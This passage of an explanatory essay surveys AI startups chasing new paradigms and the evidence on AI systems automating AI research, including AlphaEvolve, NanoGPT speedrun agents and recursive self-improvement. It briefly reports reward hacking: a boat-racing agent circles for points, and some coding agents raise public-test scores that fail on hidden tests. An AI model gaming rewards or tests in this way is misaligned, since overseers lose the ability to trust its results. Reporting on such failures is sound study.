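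The leading companies have far more to spend. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest up to about $740 billion in data centres and other long-lived assets in 2026, according to figures Fortune reported in October. At that rate, they would spend $23 billion in about 11 days. Some of this money pays for warehouses and for computers that other companies rent, so the gap in research spending is smaller, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

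Investors can back a neolab without thinking it will probably succeed. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation. The new investors therefore own roughly a fifth of it. If success made the company worth $500 billion, their share would be worth about $110 billion, so a 1% chance of success would be enough for them to break even on average.

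A large funding round is therefore weak evidence that a new design works. According to Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*, Ben Spector, a 25-year-old PhD student, had no product in mind when he pitched his neolab Flapping Airplanes to investors. The company raised $180 million in January 2026 and, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*, had raised another $1 billion by October, still without a product.

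### AMI Labs and world models

LeCun's AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. Three months later, he said that better language models could be one path to human-level AI, but "kind of a slow way", according to Observer. He objects mainly that they are built around language, while cameras and other sensors produce messier data that is much harder to predict.

A model that tries to predict every pixel of a video wastes effort on details nobody could predict, such as the position of each blade of grass. JEPA avoids this by predicting a compressed description of the scene. During training, the system sees part of a video, $x$, and has to predict the description of a hidden part, $y$. Its error is

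$$\lVert P(E(x)) - E'(y) \rVert$$

The encoder $E$ turns video into lists of numbers, and the predictor $P$ predicts the list for the hidden part. If $E$ gave every video the same list, the predictions would be perfect but the system would learn nothing. To prevent this, the system takes its targets from $E'$, a slowly changing copy of $E$ that training doesn't adjust directly.

The best-known result came from Meta before LeCun left. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could then direct robot arms in two laboratories to pick up and place unfamiliar objects, although it had no data from those robots. Given a picture of the goal, it predicted the results of different movements and chose the ones that would bring the scene closest to the picture. Planning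 each action took about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes for a system that generated pixels, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026).

V-JEPA 2 is less of a break with current AI than LeCun's criticism might suggest. Both its encoder and its predictor are transformers, so the radical part is what the network predicts. It also improved on the first V-JEPA in small steps. More data raised its average accuracy on six recognition tests by 1.0 percentage point, a larger model added 1.5 points, and longer training added 0.8. Sharper and longer videos brought the total gain to 4.0 points.

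LeCun's group has since worked out when this kind of learning should succeed. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, studied a version that prevents cheating by forcing the descriptions to follow a bell curve. Suppose the world has hidden variables, such as an object's position and speed, and each has a correlation of $\rho$ between one moment and the next. A description that is a mixture of linear, quadratic and higher-order functions of those variables then has a correlation of

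$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \dots \le \rho$$

where the shares $w_1, w_2, w_3, \dots$ add up to one. If $\rho$ is 0.9, a purely linear description scores 0.9 and a purely quadratic one only 0.81. Training for predictability therefore pushes the system towards a simple, undistorted copy of the hidden variables, which it can use to plan.

The guarantee holds only if the hidden variables are independent and each follows a bell curve. Many don't follow one; a door, for example, is usually either open or shut. How the training data is collected also matters. In a test with a simulated robot arm, the system recovered the joint angles almost perfectly (an $R^2$ of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect) when the data covered all positions evenly. When the data came from an arm pursuing goals, $R^2$ never exceeded 0.5, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026).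 This is a problem for a company that wants to build useful robots, which spend most of their time pursuing goals.

Newer systems are improving quickly, but on short tasks. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a model with only 15 million weights that learns directly from pixels and plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on much larger networks. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, October 2026) describes a similar model trained to suggest actions as well as predict their effects. Across ten simulated tasks, with goals usually 25 steps away, it succeeded 93.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel. When the goals in four of those tasks were 100 steps away, it succeeded 46.2% of the time, compared with 10.9% for LeWorldModel.

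The latest claim came in late October, when LeCun and Randall Balestriero reported that a small model with good training data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger (Cadot, 2026, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*). But a better picture is only useful to AMI if it leads to better decisions. Stronger evidence would be a JEPA system that carries out long tasks in unfamiliar places better than a robot controlled by a language model with the same training compute, especially if its advantage grew with scale as the transformer's did.

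Like AMI, World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, is building world models. In September it introduced Atlas, which generates images, video and 3D scenes. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes the model as a transformer whose performance improves with training compute, so the company is applying much of the language-model recipe to a different kind of data. World Labs is also one of the few neolabs with products. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model startup Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". If the comparison is fair, they are about seven years behind language models. The first-person video they need is also much harder to collect than text.

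### Ineffable Intelligence and learning from experience

Silver's Ineffable Intelligence aims to build AI without human data. Its investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe the goal as a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge, from basic movements to intellectual breakthroughs, through its own experience and with no pretraining. Byrnes makes a similar argument, that copying people won't take a system far beyond them. AlphaGo's most famous move in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol was one that the program estimated only one human player in 10,000 would choose.

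The aim of reinforcement learning is to increase the expected total reward:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below one that makes distant rewards count for less. The first reward is hard to get. Suppose a task takes ten steps with ten options at each, and the system gets a reward only if all ten choices are right. Random attempts succeed once in 10 billion tries, while a system that has learned enough from people to choose correctly half the time at each step succeeds about once in a thousand.

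Even a game of Go between two terrible players has a winner, but few real tasks have such a clear result, and it is often unclear what should earn a reward. OpenAI researchers once trained agents to race boats in a video game, and the agents went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race.

Ineffable has no product and has published no major result, so the best evidence is its founders' earlier work. Three of the six people Silver recruited as "cofounders" in 2026 had worked with him on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the strategy game StarCraft II. But AlphaStar first learned from recordings of human games. AlphaZero is a better example of learning without human games because it started with only the rules, though those rules also gave it a perfect simulator to practise in.

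Another startup, Induction Labs, has come closer to Silver's aim outside games. It let a model explore a computer terminal on its own, and the model reached up to five times as many situations as one that followed a fixed strategy. The company then used only this experience to train a second model to predict how a terminal responds to commands. That model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one benchmark, according to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore*. The company says only that this training stage used no human data, so earlier stages may have used some. A terminal responds instantly and exactly, which makes it unusually easy to learn from.

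Richard Sutton, who taught Silver and helped to found reinforcement learning, has started Oak Lab with a related aim. Its agents are meant to keep learning for as long as they run. Sutton thinks this is necessary because the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He says language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, which suggests he sees them as a component of it rather than a mistake.

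Ineffable's approach would look much more promising if a system trained without human data became better than experts at something that has no exact rules and is hard to simulate, such as laboratory work. It would look more promising still if the system learned its second subject faster than its first. Otherwise, the company may just be building a series of systems like AlphaZero, each superb at one thing.

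### Symbolic reasoning

Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, compares a language model to a net whose mesh gets finer with more data and weights but always has holes. He argues that a trained model can recombine what it has stored but can't form truly new concepts, because its weights no longer change. His company, Unreasonable Labs, therefore combines language models with a symbolic system, in which concepts and the links between them are explicit and can change while the system works. The company raised $13.5 million in March 2026, about 1% of what AMI or Ineffable raised.

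Its early demonstration is weak evidence. An engineer asked for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and the system proposed a layered, scaly lattice like a butterfly's wing. Transformer's writer and editor gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, and got something similar. Scientists had also published papers on such lattices for decades.

Two independent researchers, Case and Danger, ran a cleaner experiment in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their program, AlexNot, contains no neural network. It tackles ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles where the solver must work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. AlexNot searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, and trades accuracy against simplicity so that it doesn't just memorise them. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles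 at $0.000035 each. When the researchers combined it with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, the combination scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, better than either alone.

Leading language models score much higher on these puzzles, though they cost far more to run. The result suggests that symbolic search is an inexpensive addition to neural networks, and Case and Danger say the field shouldn't return to purely symbolic AI. Language models already benefit from symbolic tools. For example, a language model produced the Riemann proof, and Lean could check its steps by exact logical rules. To justify a new design, Unreasonable Labs would need to solve problems that the same language model can't solve with ordinary tools and the same amount of computation.

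### Neural operators

Accelerated Understanding has dropped the transformer altogether. Its founders, the Caltech professor Anima Anandkumar and the engineer Benedikt Jenik, think the focus on language puts humans at the centre of intelligence, and they want to put physics there instead. Their model uses neural operators, which Anandkumar helped to develop. A transformer processes a list of separate tokens, while a neural operator processes a quantity that varies continuously, such as the temperature across a chip. In a typical layer, the new value at point $x$ is

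$$v_{\text{new}}(x) = \sigma\left(W v(x) + \int \kappa(x,y)\,v(y)\,dy\right)$$

$W$ adjusts the old value at that point, $\kappa$ describes how much every other point $y$ influences it, and $\sigma$ is an activation function. The network learns $W$ and $\kappa$. Because the rule applies to continuous quantities, engineers can train the network on a coarse grid and use it on a finer one. The integral resembles the weighted average in attention, so this leap also has familiar parts.

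The company's main published result is that its model took in five trillion pieces of data in one prompt, about five million times what leading language models can usually handle, according to AsiaOne's *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus* (2026). The comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because a cube with 17,000 grid points along each side has about five trillion points, and most of them have nearly the same values as their neighbours, unlike neighbouring words in a book.

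The size of the prompt also doesn't show how accurate the answers are. A good test would be whether one model could match specialised simulators in several areas, such as weather, chip design and geology, at a lower cost. A model that passed would still be a general model of physics, and would need other systems to read a contract or write a program. It is more likely to become a part of general AI than a complete design for it.

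### Safe Superintelligence and the "age of research"

Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, has raised $8 billion, $5 billion of it from Nvidia, without saying what it is building. Sutskever has assured investors only that he has some promising ideas to investigate. He divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He thinks developers are now back in an age of research, "just with big computers".

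Progress in 2026 fits this only partly. OpenAI credits its falling pretraining loss to both long-term research and more compute, so new ideas mattered, but scaling still worked. Sutskever was wrong, at least so far, if he meant that developers could no longer get far by enlarging language models, but he may have been right if he meant that good ideas had become scarcer than computers.

Nobody outside Safe Superintelligence can say whether its method works. A sudden large purchase of computing power might be a sign that it does, since researchers usually scale up an idea after it succeeds in small tests. But the company could just as easily make that purchase because investors had given it the money. It says its only planned product is safe superintelligence, so there may be no weaker public version to test first.

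### Which criticisms of language models have held up?

All these companies assume that language models lack something important. Some of the arguments for this now look weak. In 2023 LeCun argued that a model that writes one token at a time must eventually go wrong, because small risks of error build up over a long answer, as they do over the steps of a proof. With one mistake in 10,000 tokens, an answer of 100,000 tokens would be correct about once in 22,000 tries. This assumes that mistakes are permanent, but reasoning models can notice them and go back, and programs such as Lean can reject bad steps. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was originally 17 million lines long, which would have been hopeless if LeCun's argument were right.

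Cao's claim that language models can't invent anything truly new is also much weaker than it was. Zvi's *AI #189* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, using an average of three hours of computing per problem. The next month, according to Bauschard's *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture about the limits of computation within five hours of each other. Most human inventions recombine known ideas, so even if Cao replied that these proofs do too, that would be a strange reason to give up on language models.

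Researchers disagree about whether language models contain a model of the world. In 2022, one team trained a small GPT-style network on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found that it represented the board internally, although it had never been shown one. A later transformer learned to give nearly perfect driving directions in New York, but its internal map contained many impossible streets. Good predictions can therefore come from a poor map, which supports LeCun's worry, though both networks were far smaller than leading models.

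Two other criticisms still look strong. Most language models stop learning when training ends, apart from what they can keep in the current text or in notes. AI systems also need far more experience than people do. Florida requires learner drivers to practise for 50 hours, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles and billions more in simulation. The comparison slightly overstates people's advantage, because a learner has already spent 16 years seeing how things move. The need for so much experience isn't specific to language models, since Waymo's driving system isn't one. Any new design would have to solve this problem too, and Flapping Airplanes has raised its money largely to work on it.

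LeCun's best-known claim was that AI wouldn't reach human level "just by scaling LLMs". Developers have already added reinforcement learning, tools and long reasoning to LLMs. If such additions lead to general AI, his claim will still be true, but it won't have been a good reason to start again with a different design.

### Magic's case for small improvements

Magic, an outside organisation, has chosen the incremental path. It thinks pretraining, reinforcement learning and the ability to handle long texts are enough to build superhuman coding agents. Since it can't afford as many chips as the leaders, it has concentrated on getting more out of each one. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026) reported that its method needed less than a tenth of the compute of leading open models.

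Magic compared base models, meaning models after pretraining but before any post-training. It measured how well they predicted text that it had kept out of its own training data, in bits per byte:

$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p_i$$

As with pretraining loss, $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Dividing by $B$, the length of the text in bytes, makes models comparable even if they split text into different tokens. Magic trained its model at several sizes, fitted a curve to the results, and calculated how much compute it would need to match each competitor. The table shows how many times more compute each competitor had used.

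| Test material | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48 | 31 | 47 |
| Research papers | 45 | 41 | 35 |
| Worked solutions to maths problems | 127 | 58 | 15 |

The code result doesn't depend much on the curve. A Magic model trained with $1.58 \times 10^{23}$ operations scored 0.202, the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was trained with 61 times as many. Magic says its model's training run cost about $500,000.

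The gain is less general than it appears in the table, because Magic chose its training data to favour software and AI research over subjects such as local news and sport. Some competitors have also released newer models. Magic estimates that Kimi K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, which would cut Magic's lead on code from 31-fold to about 12-fold. Magic couldn't test the base models behind Claude, Gemini or GPT, because those companies don't release them.

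After a short round of reinforcement learning, Magic's largest model solved 72% of a private set of competition maths problems. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 65%, Claude 5.1 98% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. The other models probably received much more reinforcement learning, so the comparison isn't a fair test of pretraining. But it shows how much work remains to turn an efficient base model into a leading product.

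Magic says it started with a few big bets, but that its progress came from "tens of changes" to the design, optimizer, training objective and data. Its efficiency rose 505-fold between late 2024 and September 2026. If there were 30 changes, each would have needed to improve efficiency by an average of only 23%. About half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, went to catching up with Nemotron 3 Ultra, the most efficient of the open models by Magic's own measure.

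The company also deals sensibly with the problem of small tests by trying each change on three models that span a hundredfold range of compute, and keeping it only if the trend suggests it will help at full scale. Many tricks that speed up tiny models failed this test. Magic hasn't yet released its model, and the claim will be much easier to judge when other people can use it. If the claim holds up, a small team can make large gains without leaving the current paradigm.

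### What the leading companies are doing

The leading companies aren't relying only on scale either. A Google DeepMind analysis lists a fundamental change in AI technology as one of four routes beyond human-level AI, according to Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”*. Much like the neolabs, it identifies continual learning, understanding the surroundings and decision-making as weak points of current models. DeepMind has also built Genie 3, which turns a written description into an interactive world, although the world stays consistent for only a few minutes.

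They also hire the people most likely to find a new design. OpenAI recruited Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, to study new architectures. Meta hired Tim Brooks, who had been leading DeepMind's work on world models. Researchers move the other way as well. AMI began as a project inside Meta with Mark Zuckerberg's support. Meta could easily have afforded to continue it, but LeCun left when the company's priorities shifted to catching up with its competitors.

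A leader could still return to an idea after an outsider had proved it. AMI's entire $1.03 billion is about half a day of the capital spending that the four large technology companies planned for 2026, so it can make sense for them to let neolabs pay for the failures and then copy or buy what succeeds. This strategy works only if they recognise the success in time and can learn how it works, which is one reason for a neolab to keep its methods secret.

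Some of the leading companies will profit from the neolabs whether or not the neolabs succeed. David Silver's lab, Ineffable, runs its research on Google Cloud (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*), so part of the money that investors gave him to overtake Google, his former employer, is going to Google.

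## Can AI systems find better designs themselves?

Companies can use AI systems, alongside people, to look for new designs. The systems propose changes to a program, test them and build on whatever works. If the search improves the models that run it, each round could make the next one more effective, which is the idea behind recursive self-improvement.

### How AlphaEvolve works

The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes as a loop:

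1. An engineer supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is a second program that runs any candidate and scores it.
2. AlphaEvolve takes some of the better programs from its database and puts them in a prompt.
3. Language models suggest changes to the code. A fast version of Gemini supplies many ideas, and a more powerful version supplies more carefully considered ones.
4. The evaluator runs and scores each new program.
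5. The results go into the database, and an evolutionary algorithm chooses the programs for the next round.

According to Google Cloud, the last step also decides which changes to combine, so the search includes recombination. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the loop to natural selection. The main difference is that the mutations can be educated guesses, because the language model has learned from a great deal of published code, whereas Arthur and Polak's program wired circuits together at random.

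Google has used the results in its own systems.

| What AlphaEvolve improved | Gain in that part | Gain overall |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling of jobs in data centres | No separate figure | 0.7% of Google's computing resources recovered |
| A kernel (a small program for one calculation on a chip) used in training Gemini | 23% faster | 1% less training time |
| A kernel for attention | Up to 32.5% faster | No figure published |
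| A circuit in a future AI chip | Unnecessary bits removed | No figure published |

These steps are valuable but small. Alphabet expects to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026 (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*), and 0.7% of that is about $1.4 billion. But saving 1% of training time is a compute-equivalent gain of only 1.01. Matching the 7.9-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured between the LSTM and the modern transformer would take about 200 such steps. The Gemini kernel must have taken up only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

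AlphaEvolve's best-known discovery was also a small step. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method, which nobody had beaten in this setting for 56 years. AlphaEvolve found it by improving a program that searches for such methods. The improvement took 15 successive mutations, including changes to the program's optimizer, its starting weights and the quantity it tried to minimise. Small edits can therefore add up to a substantially different program, as long as each intermediate version scores well enough to be kept.

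### What the searches change

A high final score doesn't show whether a system invented something or just adjusted the settings. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) looked at every edit in 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The tasks came from mathematics and competitive programming, and each run had 100 rounds.

Tuning was the most common kind of edit, but other kinds were more likely to help. The odds of a better score were about 1.6 times as high for edits that changed the program's structure, and 3.6 times as high for those that added an outside software library. The second figure is based on only 104 edits, and the AI model's labels for this category often differed from those of human checkers. The result for structural edits differs from Fisher's model, in which larger changes are less likely to help. A language model's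 knowledge may explain this, but structural edits may also have come earlier in a run, when improvements were easier to find.

Much of the later work was unnecessary. Pelleriti and colleagues took 15 programs from partway through the runs and adjusted only their numerical settings, using a standard tuning method and just 24 tests per program. Thirteen of the tuned programs matched or beat the best score from the full run. About 30% of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier, and this share grew during nearly every run.

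On the programming problems, two of the four systems often raised their scores on the public tests in ways that didn't carry over to the hidden tests. On one problem, a system's public score improved while its rating on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 points. An AI developer could have the same problem if a change helps a small test model but not the full-sized one.

### Agents on the NanoGPT speedrun

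The NanoGPT speedrun is closer to real AI research. AI systems share the credit for four of its records, and METR describes what they changed.

| System | Main changes | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Hiverge | How the chips share the work, and how some layers connect | Engineering and design adjustments |
| Locus | Merged steps in calculating the loss | Engineering |
| Aster | How a kernel reads from memory | Engineering |
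| Station | A higher minimum learning rate, and short texts early in training | Tuning and a known training method |

All four records imported or adapted existing ideas, and METR rated none of those ideas as deep. But people have produced only one clear breakthrough in the competition, the Muon optimizer. If AI systems made breakthroughs at the same rate per record, there would be about a 95% chance of none in four records. Station also found that the program had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months.

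The records leave out failed attempts, and each record has a human co-author whose contribution is unclear. In July, METR (2026) avoided both problems by running six agents without human help, starting from record 78. It also interviewed two experienced contributors, whose answers implied that a 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour. METR then looked for the budget at which people become better value than an agent, which it calls the expenditure horizon.

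The best agents had a horizon of about $3,000, the budget beyond which human work was the better investment. Spending that much on a person's work would yield an improvement of around 1.2%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise when METR retested their final programs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though METR thought the competition's organiser would accept only about 70% of the best models' changes.

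In August, newer models did much better in a related competition that counts training steps instead of minutes. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models, each with eight advanced chips and no internet access. The agents started with a program that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600.

| Model | Best result, in steps | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
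|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

Fable 5 worked for more than eight days, but its progress slowed sharply. It saved 280 steps in the first day and only 284 in the following week. The ranking is uncertain because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one. After a day, two runs by the same model typically differed by about 54 steps, more than the difference between Fable 5 and Opus 5 at that point.

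None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The winning changes resembled published ones, such as averaging the weights near the end of training or limiting the size of updates. The agents couldn't look these up, but they may have learned about them during their own training, so the results could partly reflect memory. Most models found similar ideas, and the best models stood out because they tested those ideas more carefully. They repeated borderline experiments, returned to ideas that had failed with an earlier version, and removed changes that had stopped helping.

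When Fable 5 could no longer improve the program with single changes, it tried pairs of changes that were each harmful alone. One of these pairs saved 31 steps. Testing changes in pairs is a way to escape the local peaks in Kauffman and Levin's theory.

Results from other tests are less impressive. Prime Intellect reports that in a test by the company Intology, agents with about 2.7 days and no internet access recovered less than 10% of the progress humans had made in five months. Several groups are running agents on the speedrun's code, including Recursive Superintelligence, a neolab that wants to build AI that improves itself. All these experiments use a very small model, and a method that improves a small model may not improve a large one.

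### Why proofs are easier to search for

AI systems have done far more impressive work in mathematics. In 2025, Google DeepMind gave AlphaEvolve more than 50 open problems, and it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. In November 2026, Claude helped the mathematician Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis, and several proof-checkers confirmed the result. These results make it hard to argue that language models can't have good research ideas.

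But a program like Lean can check a proof reliably with little compute, while tests of AI designs are noisy. Suppose 1% of proposed changes help, and a test passes all of them but also 5% of the useless ones. Out of 1,000 changes, about 10 helpful ones and 50 useless ones will pass, so only one in six of the changes that pass helps. If the test passes only one useless change in 1,000, about 90% of the changes that pass help. Prime Intellect set roughly this standard, which required eight training runs for each claimed record.

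Researchers can afford to repeat a test eight times when the model is tiny. But METR points out that they may have to spend millions of dollars on computing before they know how well a new pretraining method works on a leading model. At $1 million a test, a $10 million budget pays for 10 tests. If 1% of ideas are good, the chance that at least one of those 10 is good is only about 10%. At $100 a test, the same budget pays for 100,000 tests, which would turn up about 1,000 good ideas.

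Some AI research takes less time and computing power to check. Engineers can time a new kernel in moments and confirm its output is correct, which helps explain why AlphaEvolve did so well with kernels. METR also expects that some improvements to post-training and to the efficiency of finished models can be tested with little computing power. For pretraining, developers can try an idea on several small models and extrapolate, as Magic does. AI should therefore speed up these kinds of research first, and most of them belong to the incremental path.

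A design is hardest for an automated search to find when its advantage appears only at scale. If Gundlach and colleagues' curves also hold for models smaller than those they tested, the transformer and the LSTM would tie at about a 200th of the compute at which the researchers measured the 7.9-fold gain. An automated search that ran its tests with less compute than that would then have rejected the transformer.

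### The compute bottleneck

Suppose a laboratory spends a share $s$ of its research budget on running experiments and the rest on people who think of ideas and write code. If AI makes that second part $a$ times cheaper, the same budget pays for more tested ideas by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/a}$$

If experiments take half of a laboratory's budget and AI makes everything else ten times cheaper, the laboratory can test about 1.8 times as many ideas. Even if ideas and code were free, it could test only twice as many. This limit is called the compute bottleneck. Weitzman's model of recombination implies a similar limit on economic growth.

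In most of METR's own runs, experiments made up 70–90% of the cost. If the agents' thinking had been free, the same money would have paid for only 11–43% more experiments. METR says its set-up was probably inefficient, so a well-run laboratory should do better. AI systems that do research also need chips to run on, which a company could otherwise use for experiments.

The bottleneck is one reason to be careful with figures on code output. Anthropic has reported that its staff add eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. But if experiments take half the budget, doubling the productivity of the other half increases the number of tested ideas by only a third.

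The formula assumes that AI can't make the experiments themselves more useful, which is probably too pessimistic. If better judgment doubled the share of tests that succeed, progress would double without more computing power. More efficient training also reduces the computing power each later experiment needs, so the same amount can run more of them.

Agents can sometimes replace a training run with a much smaller calculation. In the speedrun experiments, DeepSeek V4 Pro tried several optimizer rules on a small artificial problem and dropped them without using a training run. But such shortcuts can mislead. Kimi K3 found new settings for the Muon optimizer that looked almost perfect in a simulation but made the real model slightly worse.

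Google DeepMind researchers have proposed a more systematic shortcut called Dream-RSI. It turns records of past searches into simulators, where agents can try thousands of search strategies without repeating the original experiments, according to Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*. This should work best for designs similar to those in the records and worst for radically new ones, because nobody has run anything like them.

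### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI report

Google has given two different accounts of how much AI speeds up its research. In October 2026, DeepMind's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model found no significant overall acceleration. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the main figures.

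DeepMind based this judgment partly on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but people still had to contribute to about 88% of code changes. Engineers handed 11.9% of changes over completely to an agent in September, up from 7.5% in April. People were still essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run had gone wrong.

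DeepMind also tracks Gemini's progress with an index of 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 afterwards. That is about 30% faster, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so the data are too noisy to show whether progress sped up. Argon scored above the trend, and DeepMind attributed this to extra investment and computing power.

That same month, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini was already helping to create its successor. In an interview published at the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, named recursive self-improvement as a major reason for Gemini's recent gains, though not the only one. He gave no figure for its contribution, according to unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026).

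The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because AI can contribute to many improvements without speeding up the whole process much, especially if experiments are the bottleneck. DeepMind also released another model, Gemini 4 Neon, between the report and the interview. But the timing makes it hard to credit AI with most of the improvement. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports that Kavukcuoglu traced much of it to DeepMind's investments and bets from six or seven months earlier, and said there had been no sudden change. The models available to help with research in the spring were weaker than today's.

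Both accounts also serve the company's interests. A safety report that finds no acceleration supports a low risk rating, while an executive who describes self-improving models makes the company look like a leader. The October figures deserve more weight because they include measurements, though DeepMind chose what to measure.

OpenAI expects more. In November its chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it already has in mathematics. Some evidence supports this possibility. AI has contributed to the design of OpenAI's latest models, and the company's pretraining loss has been falling much faster this year. Loss is also a precise score, which gives an automated search a clear target.

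The comparison with mathematics is weaker because improvements to AI designs are harder to check than mathematical results. A rapid series of improvements seems most likely where ideas can be tested reliably on small models. An AI system could also produce thousands of promising ideas that each need a large training run to test, but OpenAI would still have to decide which few to try.

### Could language models discover their own successor?

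If AI systems could find better designs themselves, the choice between improving language models and looking for a new paradigm would matter much less. A developer could keep improving its models incrementally until they were good enough to find the new paradigm themselves. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs Convergent Research, gives the example of continual learning. He told the publication Transformer that scaling needn't solve that problem directly, because a language model working as a researcher might invent a solution.

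But Marblestone doesn't expect this soon, because he thinks it will be too hard for language models to move beyond their own paradigm. The speedrun experiments partly support this view. Across 153 runs, some lasting more than a week, capable models kept returning to variations on published methods. Most recent AI research is about transformers, so a model trained on it may be less able to come up with other designs.

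However, the experiments weren't a fair test of this because they rewarded small, quick improvements to an existing program. Agents had little reason to rethink the whole design, and the winning changes were mostly to the optimizer. Prime Intellect was surprised by the lack of new ideas but couldn't tell whether the agents or the competition was responsible.

Byrnes is doubtful for a different reason. He expected language models to be one more research tool, much like a search engine. DeepMind's account of its own work partly supports this view, since people still choose the directions. But an AI system has worked alone for eight days and closed four-fifths of the gap to a human record, which no search engine could do. The word "tool" therefore already understates AI's role in research on familiar designs. Byrnes may still be right about the search for a new paradigm, because nobody has published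 a case of an AI system finding one.

The next paradigm might not require a new idea. Nearly all the parts of the transformer were already known, and recombining known parts is what today's agents do best. But some combinations work only when several changes are made together. Suppose AlphaEvolve were given the best translation program of 2016, a recurrent network with attention. If it removed the recurrent network, the program would lose track of word order and its score would collapse. If it added position codes first, they would make little difference, because the recurrent network already tracked word order. The search would have to make both changes at once, or keep a much worse program long enough to repair it. Fable 5's pairs of individually harmful changes were a small move of this kind. The transformer required a larger one, and its full advantage appeared only with far more computing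 power.

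## How soon would each path lead to general AI?

AI-run research could speed up either path, so we can't use it to predict which will reach general AI first. Forecasts also tend not to distinguish between when general AI will arrive, how sudden the final progress will be, and how far ahead of its rivals the first developer will be.

Suppose language models improve steadily until one of them qualifies as general AI in 2029, with several competitors a few months behind. Small steps would have brought general AI early and gradually, without giving anyone a large lead. Suppose instead that language models stall, and in 2041 an unknown laboratory finds a new learning algorithm that goes from toy problems to general AI in four months. That leap would be late and sudden, and the laboratory might be far ahead of everyone else.

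A leap doesn't always give its inventor a lead, as the transformer showed. Small steps could also bring about general AI suddenly if AI systems took over the research and sped it up greatly.

### Extending a trend

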